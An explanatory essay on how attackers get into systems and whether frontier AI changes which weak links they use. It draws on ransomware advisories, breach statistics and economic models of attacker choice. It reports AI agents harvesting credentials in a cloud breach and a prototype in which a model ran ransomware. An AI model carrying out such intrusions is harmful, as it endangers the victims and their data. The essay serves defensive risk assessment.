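# Do attackers use frontier AI on the weakest links in security?

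## How attackers break in and what AI could change

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal information, spy, extort money or cause damage. Most known break-ins have begun with one of a few easy methods, in which the attacker tricks an employee, logs in with a stolen password, or uses a software flaw that the victim has not yet fixed. Security workers often use the term "weakest link" for the way into a target that takes an attacker the least effort for the expected gain. The weakest link differs between victims, and also between attackers, since some are better at deceiving people and others at programming.

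AI systems can now do much of the work behind each of these methods, from writing a believable email to finding errors in code. Attackers could use them to do more of what they already do, or to take up methods that used to be too difficult. A company that expects more and better fraudulent email will spend its security budget differently from one that expects many attacks through unknown software flaws. An AI developer's expectations will also affect which of a model's abilities it tests before release.

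### One intrusion, from target to payment

Ransomware attacks show the whole course of an intrusion, because the attackers have to get almost to the end before anyone pays them. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers offer to sell the key that makes them readable again. One group that uses it, Medusa, has attacked hospitals, schools, insurers and manufacturers since 2021. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describe a typical Medusa attack stage by stage in their joint advisory, *#StopRansomware* (2025, last updated August 2026). The stage names, in italics here, come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

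An attack starts with *reconnaissance*, gathering information about possible victims. Medusa's attackers usually read announcements of newly found flaws and look for anyone still running the faulty software, rather than picking a particular organisation first. A hospital may therefore become a target because its remote-support program is out of date. *Resource development* means getting the tools ready, including exploits, which are pieces of code or procedures that turn a flaw into access. *Initial access* is the first entry into the victim's system or an account on it. Medusa often buys this access from an initial access broker, a specialist in breaking into systems.

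Once inside, the intruders run commands on the first machine (*execution*), preferring tools built into Windows because these attract little notice. They create an account so that they can return even if the hospital closes the original hole (*persistence*), and they control the machine remotely through connections that resemble normal web traffic (*command and control*). Because one machine is rarely worth a ransom, they find out what else is on the network (*discovery*) and steal passwords from the computers they control (*credential access*). They gain administrator privileges (*privilege escalation*) and move from machine to machine (*lateral movement*). Along the way they erase the record of their commands (*stealth*) and switch off antivirus programs (*defense impairment*).

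To make money from the break-in, the attackers gather valuable files (*collection*) and copy them to their own servers (*exfiltration*). A program then shuts down backups and databases, deletes spare copies and encrypts the rest (*impact*). A note gives the hospital 48 hours to get in touch. The attackers demand payment both for the key to its files and for a promise not to publish what they took. Medusa runs a website that names victims beside a countdown, and victims can pay $10,000 to add a day. The attackers look up the victim's published revenue before setting the ransom. Paying does not always end the extortion. A second Medusa member contacted one victim who had already paid, said the negotiator had stolen the money, and asked for half of it again.

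Real intruders go back and forth between these stages, and ATT&CK does not put them in a fixed order. An older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven ordered steps, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", and most people who speak of an attack chain have something like it in mind. The image of a chain is useful because an attacker who cannot get past one stage has usually failed altogether. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind build on this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time or skill, and argue that the main danger from advanced AI is that it could greatly reduce the time or skill those stages take. On this view, help with a stage that attackers already find easy makes little difference.

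ATT&CK adds detail to the chain. Its tactics are the attacker's goals, such as initial access, and its techniques are the specific methods of reaching each goal. Investigators at different companies can thus use the same label for the same behaviour. The labels do change, which can confuse comparisons between studies. Older work lists fourteen tactics, but there are now fifteen because MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment, according to the April edition of its *Updates* (2026). A more serious limit is that the catalogue was developed around human intruders and mostly describes what happened, regardless of who or what did it. MITRE has begun to adjust, and the October edition of its *Updates* (2026) lists new techniques that involve AI, as well as a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attackers had AI assistance.

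### Four ways in

In security, social engineering means deceiving people into handing over access, information or money. The most common form is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, a supplier or a colleague and asks the reader to open a file or type in a password. In spear phishing, the attacker first studies the victim and tailors the message. The same trick works by telephone.

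Stolen credentials let an attacker log in as a legitimate user. They include passwords and the digital tokens and keys that programs use to prove to each other that they have permission. Attackers can steal credentials themselves, guess them, or buy them from other criminals. CyberScoop, a security news site, highlighted two cases involving stolen credentials from Anthropic's account of how people misused its Claude models. Affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters took access tokens from dozens of companies' cloud accounts, and a lone activist used stolen keys against European political parties.

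Known flaws, or n-days, are software vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed, usually with a patch that fixes them. The "n" is the number of days since disclosure. Attackers can exploit such a flaw until the victim installs the patch, which can take a long time if the machine is hard to take out of service or has been forgotten.

Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them or has a fix. Updating promptly gives no protection here. Finding one has traditionally taken rare skill and a lot of time, but a group can use zero-days without finding any. CISA, FBI and HHS report that Medusa has used exploits up to a week before the public heard of the flaw, and see no sign that it develops its own. It gets them from sources that the agencies have not identified. (A maker may learn of a flaw, and even fix it, some days before announcing it, so not every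 such case is strictly a zero-day.)

One group may use all four. TechTarget reports that Akira, another ransomware gang, has got in with stolen logins, through flaws in remote-access products, by trying common passwords on many accounts and by spear phishing. The categories also overlap. If an employee types a password into a fake page and the attacker logs in with it a month later, the break-in fits both deception and stolen credentials, and the choice between them affects any count of which weak links lead to most breaches.

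### Frontier AI and uplift

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those released only to selected users, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies what happened when a small group of large US technology firms got early access to Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing, to look for flaws in software. Attackers outside such a group are limited to generally released models, older models, or open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Evidence that an attacker used AI therefore doesn't prove that they used frontier AI.

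Attackers can use AI without benefiting from it. If a fraudster sends the same scam to the same addresses as last year, with a model now correcting the grammar, and collects the same sum, the AI hasn't helped. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve without it.

Researchers can estimate uplift in a trial by giving a model to one group of people, withholding it from a similar group, and setting both the same task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a biosecurity example in which novices with several frontier models answered the same kinds of question as novices who had only ordinary internet search. The result of such a trial depends on which tools the comparison group has. A model may look impressive compared with a search engine but much less so compared with the tools a working criminal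 already has. Real attacks have no comparison group. Threat-intelligence reports, in which companies or agencies describe malicious activity they have observed or disrupted, can usually establish that an attacker used AI, but much less often what the attacker would have managed without it.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word "uplift" also implies an improvement, although access to AI may leave people's performance unchanged or make it worse. Organisations define the word differently too. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means the difference between one version of a model and the next.

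Some writers use "uplift" only for cases in which AI assists a human attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes it from "autonomy", where the AI runs the whole attack, starting with reconnaissance. Counting both as uplift is more useful for judging what attackers gain, because a person still decides to launch an autonomous attack, and the result can be compared with what that person could have done alone. An AI that ran most of an intrusion might save an expert team some time but give a novice nearly all the ability needed to carry it out.

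### Cheaper, different or new

AI could change attacks in three ways. It could make the methods attackers already use cheaper, lead attackers to switch from one existing method to another, or make new methods possible.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case that Google disclosed in September 2026. An attacker, probably financially motivated, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an agentic framework there, which is software around an AI model that lets it plan, run tools and carry out several steps of a task by itself. The AI agents searched for credentials and fixed technical problems without a human operator, and the attacker had thousands of credentials in under six hours. Criminals were already harvesting credentials in bulk with ordinary scripts, so the AI seems to have saved work on an existing method, though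 how much is hard to tell.

AI could lead attackers to switch methods. A gang that has always bought stolen logins because none of its members could write an exploit may go after unpatched software instead if a model will write exploits cheaply. Rodriguez and colleagues expect something like this, with changing costs "prompting adversary adaptation". Clear observed cases are harder to find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared two halves of a year of Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity. In the later half, attackers asked somewhat less often for help with phishing and building malicious software, and more often for help exploring networks they had already entered. This suggests a change of methods, but the data cover only requests to one company's models, and the same people may have kept phishing with another tool.

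Using a cloned voice on a live phone call may be a new method of attack. Fraudsters have long phoned people and pretended to be their boss, but very few could sound exactly like a particular boss while answering unexpected questions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at MITRE, now lists "real-time altered audio or video during live interactions" among the material attackers may use.

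*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew a similar distinction before any of today's models existed. Twenty-six researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups wrote it after a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They expected three changes unless defences improved: "Expansion of existing threats", "Introduction of new threats" and "Change to the typical character of threats".

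Their case for expansion is that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. Good spear phishing requires someone to choose a valuable target, research that person's contacts and write a plausible message. If software does part of this, more people can do it, they can do it faster, and they can target victims who weren't worth the effort before. This is almost exactly the cheaper-methods effect. The attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

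In their account, new threats have two sources. AI can do things that people cannot, such as imitate a stranger's voice, and organisations install AI systems with weaknesses that attackers can target. MITRE now keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for the second kind of threat. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) note in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

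The match is loosest for the change of character. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They thought it would ease the trade-off between mass phishing, which takes little effort but rarely works, and spear phishing, which works better but takes more effort. One sign of this, they wrote, would be a rise in spear phishing relative to other phishing, which is a shift between existing methods. But making attacks harder to trace has little to do with which method an attacker picks, and a gang that switches from buying logins to exploiting software changes its habits far more than one that writes better emails.

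Some uses of AI are hard to classify as either an old method made easier or something new. One example is an AI that writes a working exploit for a flaw within hours of the patch coming out. CISA, FBI and HHS found that Medusa uses newly announced exploits within a day, but someone else has to write them. Suppose a Medusa member could have a model write one on the afternoon of the announcement. Skilled people have always been able to study a patch and work out what it repairs, so AI would only make an existing method easier. But a gang that used to rely on phishing would have moved to a different way in. A hospital that needs a week to test and install updates would be about as exposed as if the flaw were a zero-day, so the threat would look new to the hospital.

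Whether a method is new depends on whose past one compares it with. It is least confusing to call a method new only if no attacker could use it before, and to speak of a move when a particular attacker, or attackers as a whole, change their mix of methods. The fast exploit is then an old method that takes less effort, and it may well cause a move. With this convention, it is easy to miss that a large enough gain in speed can defeat a defence that depended on attackers being slow. Brundage and colleagues imagined a related scenario in which criminals take up AI tools that find new exploits, and fully patched computers mostly withstand the attacks while older phones and laptops do not.

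## Which weak links lead to breaches

Several large companies count each year how attackers got into their victims' systems. In the latest counts, software flaws were the most common way in for some groups of victims, and deceiving employees was the most common for others. Security trainers commonly tell companies that people are their weakest link, but the counts support this only for some groups of victims. NINJIO, which sells such training, writes that criminals "are still waiting for people to slip up". None of the counts covers ordinary people who lose money to scammers.

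### Verizon's count

The best-known count of breaches is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), now in its 19th year, from the US telecoms company Verizon. The 2026 edition covers incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, drawn from Verizon's own cases and those of police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and industry groups. It includes more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, over 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, according to *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT. Verizon calls an incident a breach when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive data.

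Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a software vulnerability. Credential abuse accounted for 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials had been the most common way in in every earlier edition of the report. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gives the 31% as a share of "all breaches". However, the chart that Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reproduces is captioned "Known initial access vectors over time", so Verizon probably left out breaches where nobody could work out how the attacker got in.

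The same edition reports that 62% of breaches involved a "human element". This doesn't conflict with the 31%, because the human element covers several things that can happen at any stage of a breach, not just at entry. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition, in which credential abuse featured in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, mistakes in 14%, and people running malicious software in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the overall human element figure of about 60%, because one breach can involve several of them.

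Credential abuse is the largest part of the human element, but it isn't good evidence that anyone was careless. If an attacker logs in with a password that leaked from another company, the breach has a human element even though nobody at the victim company was fooled. The 2025 figure for breaches in which attackers deceived someone was 23%. For 2026, NINJIO gives social engineering as 16% of breach patterns, the broad types into which Verizon sorts whole breaches. Verizon's data can therefore support a figure of either 62% or 16% for people as the weak link, depending on whether the count includes every breach with a human element or only social engineering.

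Verizon's figures give little support to its claim that hackers "are shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". The human element was involved in around 60% of breaches in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), so its share has, if anything, gone up slightly. The change at the top of the list was from stolen credentials to software flaws. Verizon found that people fall for fraudulent texts and phone calls 40% more often than for phishing emails, which suggests that some of the deception has moved to the phone.

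### Other counts and their rankings

Three other companies publish figures that can be compared with Verizon's. Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) separately counts attacks on Google Cloud customers and incidents that Mandiant handled on any large cloud platform, both for the second half of 2025. Microsoft's latest Digital Defense Report (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026, and its figures on how attackers got in appear in Coker's news article *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026).

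| Whose cases | Period | Software flaws | Deceiving people | Stolen or weak credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches from many contributors | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | 31% | no entry figure | 13% |
| Mandiant, all investigations | 2025 | 32% | 17% | 9% |
| Google Cloud, its own platform | Jul–Dec 2025 | 44.5% | not listed | 27.2% |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cloud cases | Jul–Dec 2025 | 2% | 29% | 21% |
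| Coker, on Microsoft's cases | Jul 2025–Jun 2026 | 24% | 30% | not listed |

The column for deceiving people combines categories that the companies list separately. Mandiant's 17% is voice phishing (11%) plus email phishing (6%), and Microsoft's 30% is phishing (23%) plus other social engineering (7%). The remaining cases in each row involve such things as dishonest insiders, badly configured systems and break-ins through a supplier.

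Exploits are by far the most common way in across all Mandiant's cases, as they have been for six years. Email phishing fell from 22% of its cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. The common picture of an employee clicking on a bad link is therefore out of date for Mandiant's cases. In Microsoft's cases, attackers still get in more often by deceiving people than by exploiting software flaws.

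### Why the rankings disagree

In Google Cloud's report, software flaws account for 44.5% of entries on the list for Google's own platform and 2% on the list of Mandiant's cases over the same six months. The two lists cover different victims. On Google's platform, many attackers look for customers who have put faulty third-party software on a machine that anyone on the internet can reach, and some of them only want to use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Companies call in Mandiant for more serious incidents. In 73% of its cloud cases the attackers were after data, much of it in hosted services such as Salesforce. Customers of such a service don't run the software themselves, so an attacker is more likely to go after someone who can log in. Two of the groups Mandiant followed phoned their victims, one posing as IT staff and the other as an employee who needed a password reset.

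This fits the idea that the weakest link depends on the victim and the attacker. A company that keeps its customer records in a hosted service and one that runs an old web server are likely to be broken into in different ways, so an average over both doesn't describe either company. Mandiant's figures for all of 2025 have the same split. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's cloud cases, voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23%. Exploits made up 6% of those cases, compared with 32% across all its investigations.

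Small numbers of cases may exaggerate some of the changes. Google Cloud describes its figures as "a subset of observed activity" and gives no total. But the four main shares it reports for the first half of 2025 (47.1%, 29.4%, 11.8% and 2.9%) match 16, 10, 4 and 1 cases out of 34, though a multiple of 34 would also fit. If the total was 34, the jump in software exploitation on Google's platform from 2.9% to 44.5% within a year started from a single case.

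Companies also classify the same behaviour differently. In ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error or a fake test to prove the visitor is human, and persuades the visitor to run a harmful command on their own computer. Microsoft (2025) counted ClickFix separately from phishing. In the alerts that its Defender Experts team sent to customers, ClickFix accounted for 47% of initial access and phishing for 35%. Mandiant saw dozens of groups take up ClickFix in 2025, but includes it in a 13% remainder with password guessing and several other methods.

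Those Microsoft figures would mean that more than four in five attacks began by deceiving someone. But in the same edition, Microsoft's incident responders traced 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering and 18% to unpatched web systems. The figures probably differ because the two teams see attacks at different stages. Alerts include many attempts on employees' computers that go no further, while victims call responders to the attacks that got through.

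Microsoft's year-on-year comparison may overstate the growth of deception. According to Coker, phishing rose from 7% of incidents to 23%, "social engineering overall" fell from 15% to 7%, and exploitation of public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%. Phishing is a form of social engineering, so the "overall" figure can't include it and presumably covers only the cases Microsoft didn't label as phishing. Together, the two categories rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller increase than the tripling of phishing suggests. Microsoft's earlier edition put phishing and social engineering at 28% for the year to June 2025, while the new one implies 22%. Microsoft may have changed its categories or the set of cases it counts. If the earlier figure is the right one to compare with, the combined share rose only from 28% to 30%.

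Mandiant counts only cases in which it could identify the entry point, and its definitions leave some doubt even about those. "Stolen credentials" typically means that the first sign of trouble was the attacker logging in with a valid password. Investigators may not know how the attacker got the password, so some of these cases may have begun with phishing. "Prior compromise", at 10%, means that one group broke in and another took over its access, so the category doesn't show how the first group got in.

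Stolen passwords and inherited break-ins are common enough to change the ranking, depending on how many began with someone being deceived. If none did, deception accounts for 17% of Mandiant's cases. If all did, it accounts for 36%, compared with 32% for exploits. The true figure is probably in between, since some of the inherited break-ins must have begun with a software flaw. Mandiant's data are good evidence that exploits are the most common single method, but weaker evidence that software fails more often than people do.

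Overlapping categories cause a similar problem with suppliers. Verizon found that a third party was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, while Mandiant put third-party compromise at 5%. Verizon counts any breach in which an outside company played a part, while Mandiant counts only those in which the attacker got in through one. A breach that began with a flaw in a supplier's product could count toward both Verizon's 48% and its 31%.

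All of these counts also include only successes, not the number of attempts. Microsoft screens about five billion emails a day, and a method that almost never works can still produce many breaches if attackers try it often enough. A link is weak when attackers can get through it with little effort or money, and a method's share of breaches doesn't measure that.

### Fraud outside the breach counts

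Under Verizon's definition, a breach requires someone to gain access to protected data, so most scams on consumers are missing from its 22,000 cases. For example, a criminal who phones a pensioner and pretends to be from her bank can persuade her to transfer her savings without gaining that access. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that hired investigators, so they leave out these scams too.

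Some fraud against businesses is missing from breach data for the same reason. A criminal who sends a forged invoice from an outside address and gets an accounts clerk to pay it never needs access to the company's systems. Breach data do include cases in which the criminal first takes over a real mailbox and sends the request from there. Mandiant found this sort of fraud, aimed at diverting bank transfers and deposits, in 10% of its cloud cases.

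Microsoft tracks fraud separately from break-ins, and says it blocked $4 billion of fraud attempts between April 2024 and April 2025. That figure doesn't measure victims' losses, and no source here puts fraud and breaches on the same scale. Consumers seldom run servers that strangers can reach, and their phones and computers mostly update themselves, so for them the old saying that people are the weakest link is probably close to right. Anyone who uses breach data alone to judge where AI could do most harm will underrate deception.

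### Did AI cause the rise in exploitation?

When Verizon published its 2026 edition in May, its press release said that 31% of breaches "start with vulnerability exploitation in an AI world". The phrase "in an AI world" describes the times, but it is easy to read as part of the finding. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) said that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. ThaiCERT's headline then put AI-assisted exploitation and cyberattacks at 31% of recent breaches.

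Verizon's 31% is the share of breaches in which attackers got in through a software flaw, whether or not they used AI to find or exploit it. A gang that ran a five-year-old exploit by hand would count. Verizon looked at attackers' use of AI separately and concluded that AI had so far mainly helped them automate and scale techniques that defenders already know. The same Reuters story quotes that finding.

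The newest models also can't be responsible, because Verizon's data stop at the end of October 2025. Verizon notes that the data predate "the latest frontier model advancements". Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did most to raise fears about automated flaw-finding, in April 2026. Weaker models were available throughout Verizon's period, and some attackers were using them, so AI may have played some part. Verizon says that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws sooner, but nobody has worked out how many of the breaches behind the 31% would have failed without it.

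Slower patching and a growing number of flaws to patch are a good explanation for the rise in break-ins through software flaws, without any role for AI. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and defenders treat these as the most urgent to fix. Help Net Security reports that organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that the number of listed flaws needing a patch rose by nearly 50%. If victims leave more flaws open for longer, break-ins through them will rise even if attackers don't change what they do. AI might have helped people find some of the additional flaws, though neither company offers evidence of that for 2025.

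Better defences elsewhere can have the same effect. Google thinks attackers on its cloud may have turned to software flaws because stronger default settings and credential protections had closed easier routes. If so, defenders caused a real change in attackers' behaviour. Google has an interest in this explanation because it credits Google's own products, but the fall in weak-credential entries from 47.1% to 27.2% is consistent with it.

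Mandiant's longer record is also evidence against AI as the main cause, since exploits first topped its list in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The company says attackers increasingly use AI, especially early in an attack, but it does not consider 2025 "to be the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

Microsoft's latest figures run to the end of June 2026, so they include the first months after Mythos Preview appeared. Coker's article calls the rise in exploited applications, from 15% to 24%, "likely linked to attackers' use of AI tools for vulnerability discovery", but gives no evidence for the link. In its summary of the report, Microsoft (2026) says that volumes of AI-orchestrated activity remain low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. This doesn't settle whether AI contributed to the rise, because an attacker could use AI to find a flaw and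 then do everything else by hand. Verizon's next edition should help a little, since its reporting period ran from November 2025 to October 2026. But to learn how much of any further rise is due to AI, investigators would have to record how the attacker got the exploit in each breach, which an entry-point category doesn't show.

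## Why attackers choose cheap methods that already work

Breach counts show how attackers got in, but they are a poor guide to what attackers will do once AI makes some methods cheaper. Security researchers have long studied why criminals repeat a few methods and leave most known weaknesses alone. They have concluded that most attackers want money, so a method has to bring in more than it costs, on average, across everyone targeted. The same reasoning predicts where attackers will use AI.

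### What a method earns per target

Criminals who are choosing between two methods can compare what each earns on an average target:

return per target = (probability of success × gain from a success) − cost per target − (fixed cost ÷ number of targets)

The cost per target covers work that attackers repeat for each victim, such as writing a message. The fixed cost covers work they do once, however many victims they attack, and the typical example is developing an exploit.

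A hypothetical group gains $10,000 from each successful attack. Its phishing emails cost $20 a target and work 1% of the time, so they earn an average of $80 a target after costs. The group could instead spend $50,000 developing a new exploit that works 3% of the time and costs $50 a target to use. The exploit would earn an average of $250 a target before development costs, $170 more than phishing, so the group would need at least 295 targets for it to be more profitable. With only 100 targets, phishing would earn $8,000 and the exploit would lose $25,000.

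| | Phishing, return per target | Exploit, return before development | Development cost | Exploit earns more from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80 | $250 | $50,000 | 295 targets |
| AI cuts phishing to $2 a target | $98 | $250 | $50,000 | 329 targets |
| AI also cuts development to $5,000 | $98 | $250 | $5,000 | 33 targets |

If AI only makes phishing cheaper, the group has slightly more reason to stick with it. Phishing already cost little, at $20 per target against the $100 that an average target brings in, so even free phishing would raise the threshold only to 334 targets. Cheaper exploit development matters much more. A group with 100 targets would then do better to switch, since the exploit would earn $20,000 and phishing $9,800.

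The success rate can matter more than either cost. If AI made the emails convincing enough to work on 3% of targets, phishing would return $280 even at its old cost, and the exploit's return would never match that. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes fraudulent messages more persuasive or only cheaper to write.

The example leaves out some options that real criminals have. Both methods make money, so a group has to choose between them only if it is short of staff, time or targets. A small group can also share the development cost with others. If a developer sells the same exploit to ten groups with 50 targets each, the groups have 500 targets between them, enough to make the exploit more profitable than phishing even without AI.

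### Weaknesses that criminals leave alone

Many people with poor security come to no harm, and the averaging in the formula helps explain why. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a survey in which about 20% of people had used a pet's name or an important date as a password, though far fewer than 20% of people become victims. The internet had about two billion users at the time, and there were far too few attackers for each user to have one. Security experts often imagine a different situation, in which one defender faces one determined attacker who will find her weakest link.

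In Florêncio and Herley's model, many attackers target many users without knowing in advance who is careless. Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. The method works equally well for everyone, so if 100 attackers use it, they all get into the same few accounts. If each account holds $100, each attacker makes an average of a millionth of a dollar per person attacked.

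The customer with the weak password is safe because too few other people make the same mistake for a mass attack to be profitable. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence, since a mass attacker's earnings depend on how careful users are overall. Criminals only bother with weaknesses that are both common and easy to exploit.

Part of this argument depends on attacks needing human labour that AI can now replace. Florêncio and Herley thought it clearly impractical for an attacker to read through a thousand hijacked Facebook accounts looking for hints about each owner's bank username. A language model can do that reading. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) concluded that attackers could use models to scale up targeted attacks that used to need human experts, and to earn more from each exploit, for example through targeted blackmail. The paper judged that its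 own attacks were probably still too expensive to make a profit in May 2025, but expected this to change soon because the cost of models falls over time while the cost of human labour does not.

### Mass attackers and targeted attackers

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compared attackers who pick their victims with attackers whose methods are scalable, meaning that the cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked. As Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains, once an attacker has the equipment, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more to send than five million.

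Herley describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach just 386 people for that money. Tailored attacks do work more often. In one experiment, 72% of phishing emails tailored to the recipient succeeded, compared with 16% of generic ones. But a success rate 4.5 times as high doesn't come close to making up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. Personalising the spam emails would have paid off only if it added less than two thousandths of a cent to the cost of each one.

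Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so most people aren't worth an hour of a criminal's time. Companies are often better targets because many publish their revenue, which the Medusa ransomware group looks up before setting a ransom.

Picking good victims takes skill too. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), worked out how accurately an attacker has to pick them. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. If AI made attempts cheap enough that one success in 1,000 covered costs, the sign would need to be only about ten times as common.

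Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make tailored attacks cheaper, but how cheap they must be depends on what each victim is worth. Two thousandths of a cent buys very little text from a language model, so the least profitable spam may stay generic. Attackers who hope to make thousands of dollars from each victim can afford much more. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model ran a ransomware attack for about $0.70 in usage fees. Ransomware gangs have favoured large victims, with average payouts above $2 million, but the researchers argue that automation would make smaller victims worth attacking.

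With a 3% success rate and a cost of $50 a target, attackers lose money on average unless each success brings in more than $1,667, before any fixed costs. At $0.70 a target, they need only about $23. However, the $0.70 covers only the model, and a real gang would still have to collect payment from each small victim and launder the money.

### Why old exploits stay in use

Fixed costs make attackers slow to replace an exploit that still works. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models criminals who attack large numbers of machines. A new exploit costs a lot up front, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. As owners install patches, the old exploit works on fewer machines and earns less. The criminals do best to wait until its earnings have dropped enough for a new exploit to repay its cost. Under ordinary assumptions about how much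 people prefer money now to money later, the model predicts a wait of 100 to 400 days or longer.

The model also predicts that mass attackers will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and that they will rarely pay for a second exploit against the same version of a program, because the second would mostly reach the same machines as the first.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers. The data, collected in July 2013, covered up to three years for each computer. The researchers paired attacks on similar machines and measured the time between them. The second attack usually targeted the same flaw as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Second attacks on a different flaw in the same version of a program were generally the rarest, although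 for server software the difference was too small to be sure of.

Internet Explorer seemed to be an exception, because attacks on a second flaw in the same version were more common than the model predicted. The researchers traced this to a single pair of flaws. The exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with different variable names, so it took almost no work to make. In the model, attackers are ready to exploit every flaw in the special case where a new exploit costs nothing. If AI can write working exploits for a few dollars, mass attackers should start to exploit more flaws, and sooner.

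This evidence is old and comes from one company's customers. It can't link attacks to particular people, and the statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, that only a handful of people may be able to write exploits and they have no time to write more. The researchers doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. If it were true, AI would still have much the same effect, because more people would be able to write exploits.

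Medusa adopts new exploits much faster than the model predicts, perhaps because it gets them from others and never has to do all the development itself.

### The step that holds up the attack

An attack takes many steps, and AI that helps with one of them can save at most the time that step took. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on an attack, five of them writing emails. If AI writes the emails instead, the gang still works for 95 hours, so it can carry out only about 5% more attacks in the same time, however good the model is. If AI took over a step that used to take 60 hours, the gang could carry out two and a half times as many. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster part can speed up a whole program.

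Herley argued that the slow step for criminals who steal bank passwords is turning them into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that banks can't reverse. The mules often don't know what they are involved in, and each can be used for only one or two transfers before the bank starts to cancel them. If thieves can't find enough mules, an AI that steals ten times as many passwords will earn them little extra. A shortage of mules would also explain why stolen logins sold for a tiny fraction of the money they gave access to. Ransomware gangs usually avoid the problem by demanding cryptocurrency, so their bottleneck is likely to be a different step.

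The 5% limit applies to attackers who can already do every step. A novice who can't write an exploit may gain far more from help with that one step. Anyone who designs AI tests around bottlenecks, as Rodriguez and colleagues propose, therefore has to decide whose bottlenecks to test. Removing the work from one step can also change how a gang operates. If writing emails takes almost no work, the gang may send ten times as many and then lack the people to use all the logins.

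### Spies need a particular target

A criminal who fails to get into one company can try another, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's files can't switch targets. Florêncio and Herley leave spies out of their model, along with people who attack for revenge, curiosity or fame. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi et al., 2015), an earlier version of the same work, also excludes espionage, because nobody can predict a spy's motive and target and there is little data to test a model against.

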